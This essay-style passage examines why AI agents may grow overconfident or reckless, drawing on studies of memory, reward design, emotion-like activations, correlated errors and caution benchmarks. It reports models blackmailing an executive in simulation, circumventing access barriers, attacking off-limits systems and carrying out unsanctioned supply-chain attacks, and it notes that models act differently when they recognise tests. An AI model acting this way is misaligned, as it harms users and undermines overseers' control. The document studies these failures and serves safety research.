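Persistent memory gives an agent a record that lasts between sessions. In *LiveMACE* (2026), all five trading agents had smaller extreme losses with persistent memory than without it, though its effect on returns varied. If remembered successes had made the agents reckless, we would expect their worst losses to have grown. However, the comparison covers only five agents and does not measure their beliefs.

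An agent's memory can mislead it even if the memory doesn't favour successes over failures. Many agents compress their experience into short lessons, which they keep rewriting. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy was 76.6% with raw records of past attempts and 43.2% with continually rewritten lessons. The lessons often became too general. For example, an agent might shorten "this command is safe only on a test copy" to "this command is safe".

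A memory can also make an agent too cautious. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records a service as failed after a few timeouts and avoids it in later sessions, a version of the hot-stove effect.

Two existing designs could help isolate self-attribution. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares agents with memory to a baseline without it, so any extra risk must come from the memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) supplies agents with records of earlier tasks and their outcomes. An experimenter could give two copies of an agent the same record and tell only one of them that the record is its own.

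Training provides a much larger record of results, but the training algorithm doesn't try to explain them, so it can't explain them in a biased way. In group-relative policy optimisation, a common method, the model attempts a task several times, and each attempt is weighted by how far its reward is from the group's average. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and seven of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.875. Each success then counts +0.125 and the failure −0.875, so the failure has seven times the weight of any one success, whereas the trader who counts each success twice gives more weight to a success than to a failure.

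Training can still produce overconfidence in other ways. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* compared reward schemes on three small models and found that the models were most overconfident after training with the scheme that rewarded only correct answers.

A reward based only on the final result also doesn't penalize near misses. An attempt that almost destroys a user's files gets the same reward as a careful one if both pass the test, so training can strengthen a dangerous habit, much as safe landings strengthened NASA's. Developers can avoid this by rewarding the careful step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user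 who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place.

### Fear and the wish for status

Some models have internal patterns that behave a little like fear. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about taking a dose of a painkiller, and the pattern associated with "afraid" was more active when the dose was larger. In a simulated company, an early version of the model blackmailed an executive 22% of the time, and suppressing the pattern for "nervous" made blackmail more common.

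More fear doesn't always make a model more careful. Strengthening the "calm" pattern in Sonnet 4.5 reduced blackmail and cheating, but strengthening relaxed states in Claude Mythos Preview led to more destructive actions.

An agent could lose its fear through repetition only if it had a fear response that could weaken. Anthropic found that a model's emotion patterns mostly track the emotion relevant to the text it is about to produce, not a lasting mood. A response therefore has little chance to weaken from one session to the next, though it might weaken during one long session or over training. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also cautions that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. To count as evidence that the fear was the agent's own, the pattern would have to change with the agent's own history. Researchers could test this by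 having an agent take the same risk 50 times without harm and measuring the pattern each time.

An agent has no career or reputation of its own, but it learned from text written by people who do. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor who plays an assistant and falls back on human behaviour where the developer has given no guidance. An agent might therefore take a risk to look competent, as a person in its position would. This is only an argument, not evidence that agents do so. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face mentioned what its peers were doing, but that doesn't show it wanted to impress them.

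### What could make agents worse

Agents do much of their learning where mistakes do no real damage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, insists that developers train web agents only on copies of a site, mock back-ends or dry runs, because an exploring agent might otherwise press a real delete button thousands of times. The rule is sensible, but it means an agent could wipe a thousand databases in training and lose only the points its developer chose to deduct.

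The penalty for failure in training may be too small to teach an agent caution. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure earns none, and each step subtracts 0.01 points. If checking a command before running it takes one step and raises the success rate from 99.5% to 100%, the check adds 0.005 points on average but subtracts 0.01, so training discourages it. On a live system where each failure would destroy $10,000 worth of data, the same check would save $50 on average.

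Injury also removes some reckless people from dangerous activities, but a model that destroys one user's data keeps working for everyone else until its developer withdraws or retrains it.

Many copies of a model can also share a mistake. If 1,000 guides each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging a new hazard, about ten of them will get it wrong. If 1,000 copies of one agent share a single judgement with the same 1% chance of error, the expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong.

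*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely copies' errors match. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth is

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For copies of the same model it was about 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one copy achieved alone. An agent that asks a copy of itself whether an action is safe therefore gets little of the protection of a second opinion.

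Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so when an event surprises everyone, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites clearer evidence: models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

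### What could make agents better

Physicians may see too few cases of a rare disease to discover their own overconfidence, but a developer can have an agent attempt the same task many times. Hathidara points out that training already includes repeated attempts, so developers need no extra work to find out which ones succeeded. Developers can also keep records of the attempts that ended in disaster, whereas the experience of people who die or give up is lost. Once a developer corrects an agent's mistake, every copy of the agent can receive the correction.

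Researchers can also measure an agent's confidence and adjust it through training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) reports that rewarding models for calibration as well as correctness worked even on kinds of questions they had not trained on. This is encouraging for unfamiliar settings, but answering a question is simpler than carrying out a task with many steps.

An AI agent can also rehearse far more tasks before release than a climbing guide can practise climbs before her first client. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

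An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, though. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The difference in serious misbehaviour remained when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had shown such awareness, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### When the setting changes

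Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained in and those people use it in, such as a new kind of software or a live database instead of a test copy. The model may perform badly in the new setting, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralisation. It may also perform skilfully but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

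In a well-known example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning to any model that can pursue the intended goal in a new setting but consistently pursues another.

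*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) states that goal misgeneralization can happen only if the training settings are too alike, or if something else is correlated with the goal in training but not afterwards. Sandboxes may meet both conditions. In a sealed copy of a website, an agent that aims only to finish the task can behave identically to one that also aims to avoid harming outsiders, because there are no outsiders to harm. Training then can't teach the difference, which appears only when the agent reaches a live system.

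Applying goal misgeneralisation to caution relies on an analogy with much simpler agents. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from overconfidence, because the coin-collecting agent may have judged its ability and the obstacles correctly. An agent that keeps its skill in a new setting but loses its caution may do more harm than an incompetent one, which would fail before reaching anything valuable.

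### Tests of caution in unfamiliar settings

An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than a chatbot's. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent that has already taken three actions can't hedge as a chatbot can. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 90 computer-use tasks that were ambiguous, contradictory or unwise in context. On average, the models showed a bias towards pursuing the goal regardless in 80.8% of cases. The tasks were meant to provoke this, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, and an agent that refused every task would also have done well.

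Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, avoided that problem by pairing tasks. The two tasks in each of the 263 pairs differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. In one pair, a file's own data lists the approved version as 2024 but a registry lists it as 2025. An agent that acts with probability *q* without looking at the task gets both tasks right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

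Some agents noticed a problem only after taking a step they couldn't undo. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one might cancel first and then discover that it can't make the new booking. Such an agent can recognise danger but doesn't look for it beforehand.

Asking the user first would prevent some of these mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes agents' weakness at this partly to training that teaches them mainly to answer. Instructions alone don't fix it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask questions either asked every time or asked vague ones. They trained a small model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer:

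gain = log *P*(answer given the reply) − log *P*(answer without it)

A reply that raises the probability from 20% to 80% earns a large reward, and one that leaves it at 20% earns nothing. The trained model outperformed the strongest alternative on three tests, although it was smaller.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily improve an agent's results. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that its trained model matched GPT-5 on underspecified programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. An agent may also not need perfect calibration to choose when to ask. The agents in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) were overconfident, but their confidence still helped to rank tasks, so an agent could ask about the tasks where its confidence was lowest.

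OpenAI tested whether agents cause harm in realistic workplace software when instructions are ambiguous and permissions are complex. It ran each model with and without a policy that told it when to ask for approval. The share of tasks with a harmful or unauthorised outcome was:

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

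The policy more than halved Sol's rate without changing the model's skill. Astra was more careful even without the policy. In another test, which OpenAI built after training Astra, models ran into a barrier such as a message denying access. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

Astra did even better on a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Agents were given extremely hard hacking tasks and could steal the answer from a system that was off limits. Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on this kind of trap but had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that caution can carry over to a new setting.

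The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In such an attack, an agent tampers with software that its target relies on. According to OpenAI, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

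### Does caution come with capability?

On one view, better general ability will bring better judgement of danger. An agent can't avoid deleting a live database if it doesn't know what its command will do, and a more capable model should be better at predicting consequences. Astra's improvement over Sol fits this view, as does the finding by Barkan and colleagues that stronger Claude models were less overconfident in their experiments. But OpenAI also trained Astra specifically to take care with consequential actions, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from capability alone.

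The opposing position is that an agent can become more capable without becoming more cautious. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* offers a theoretical reason. If an agent plans by predicting what each action will do and then scoring the result, better predictions help it avoid outcomes that it scores badly. But if its scoring ignores harm to outsiders, better predictions only make it more effective at reaching the wrong goal.

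Several measurements support this position. Liu and colleagues found that models' ability to refrain from acting was largely independent of their ability to complete tasks. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning training made models more accurate but worse at declining unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing seven reasoning models with versions that lacked this training. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) cites OpenAI figures in which the rate of destructive behaviour in simulations rose from 0.003% for GPT-5.5 to 0.019% for its successor, Sol.

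These results suggest that capability is not enough by itself, though it may still help. Models from different companies have had different safety training, which could hide a benefit of capability in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. A fairer test would give models of different ability the same training in caution, then try them in settings that none had seen.

An AI agent may also judge the danger well enough and still take the risk. The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* often expressed doubt and then gave a definite answer anyway. In a subset of AISI's simulations where violations were especially likely, in every run Astra considered what it was allowed to do, but it often went beyond those limits. It frequently asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.
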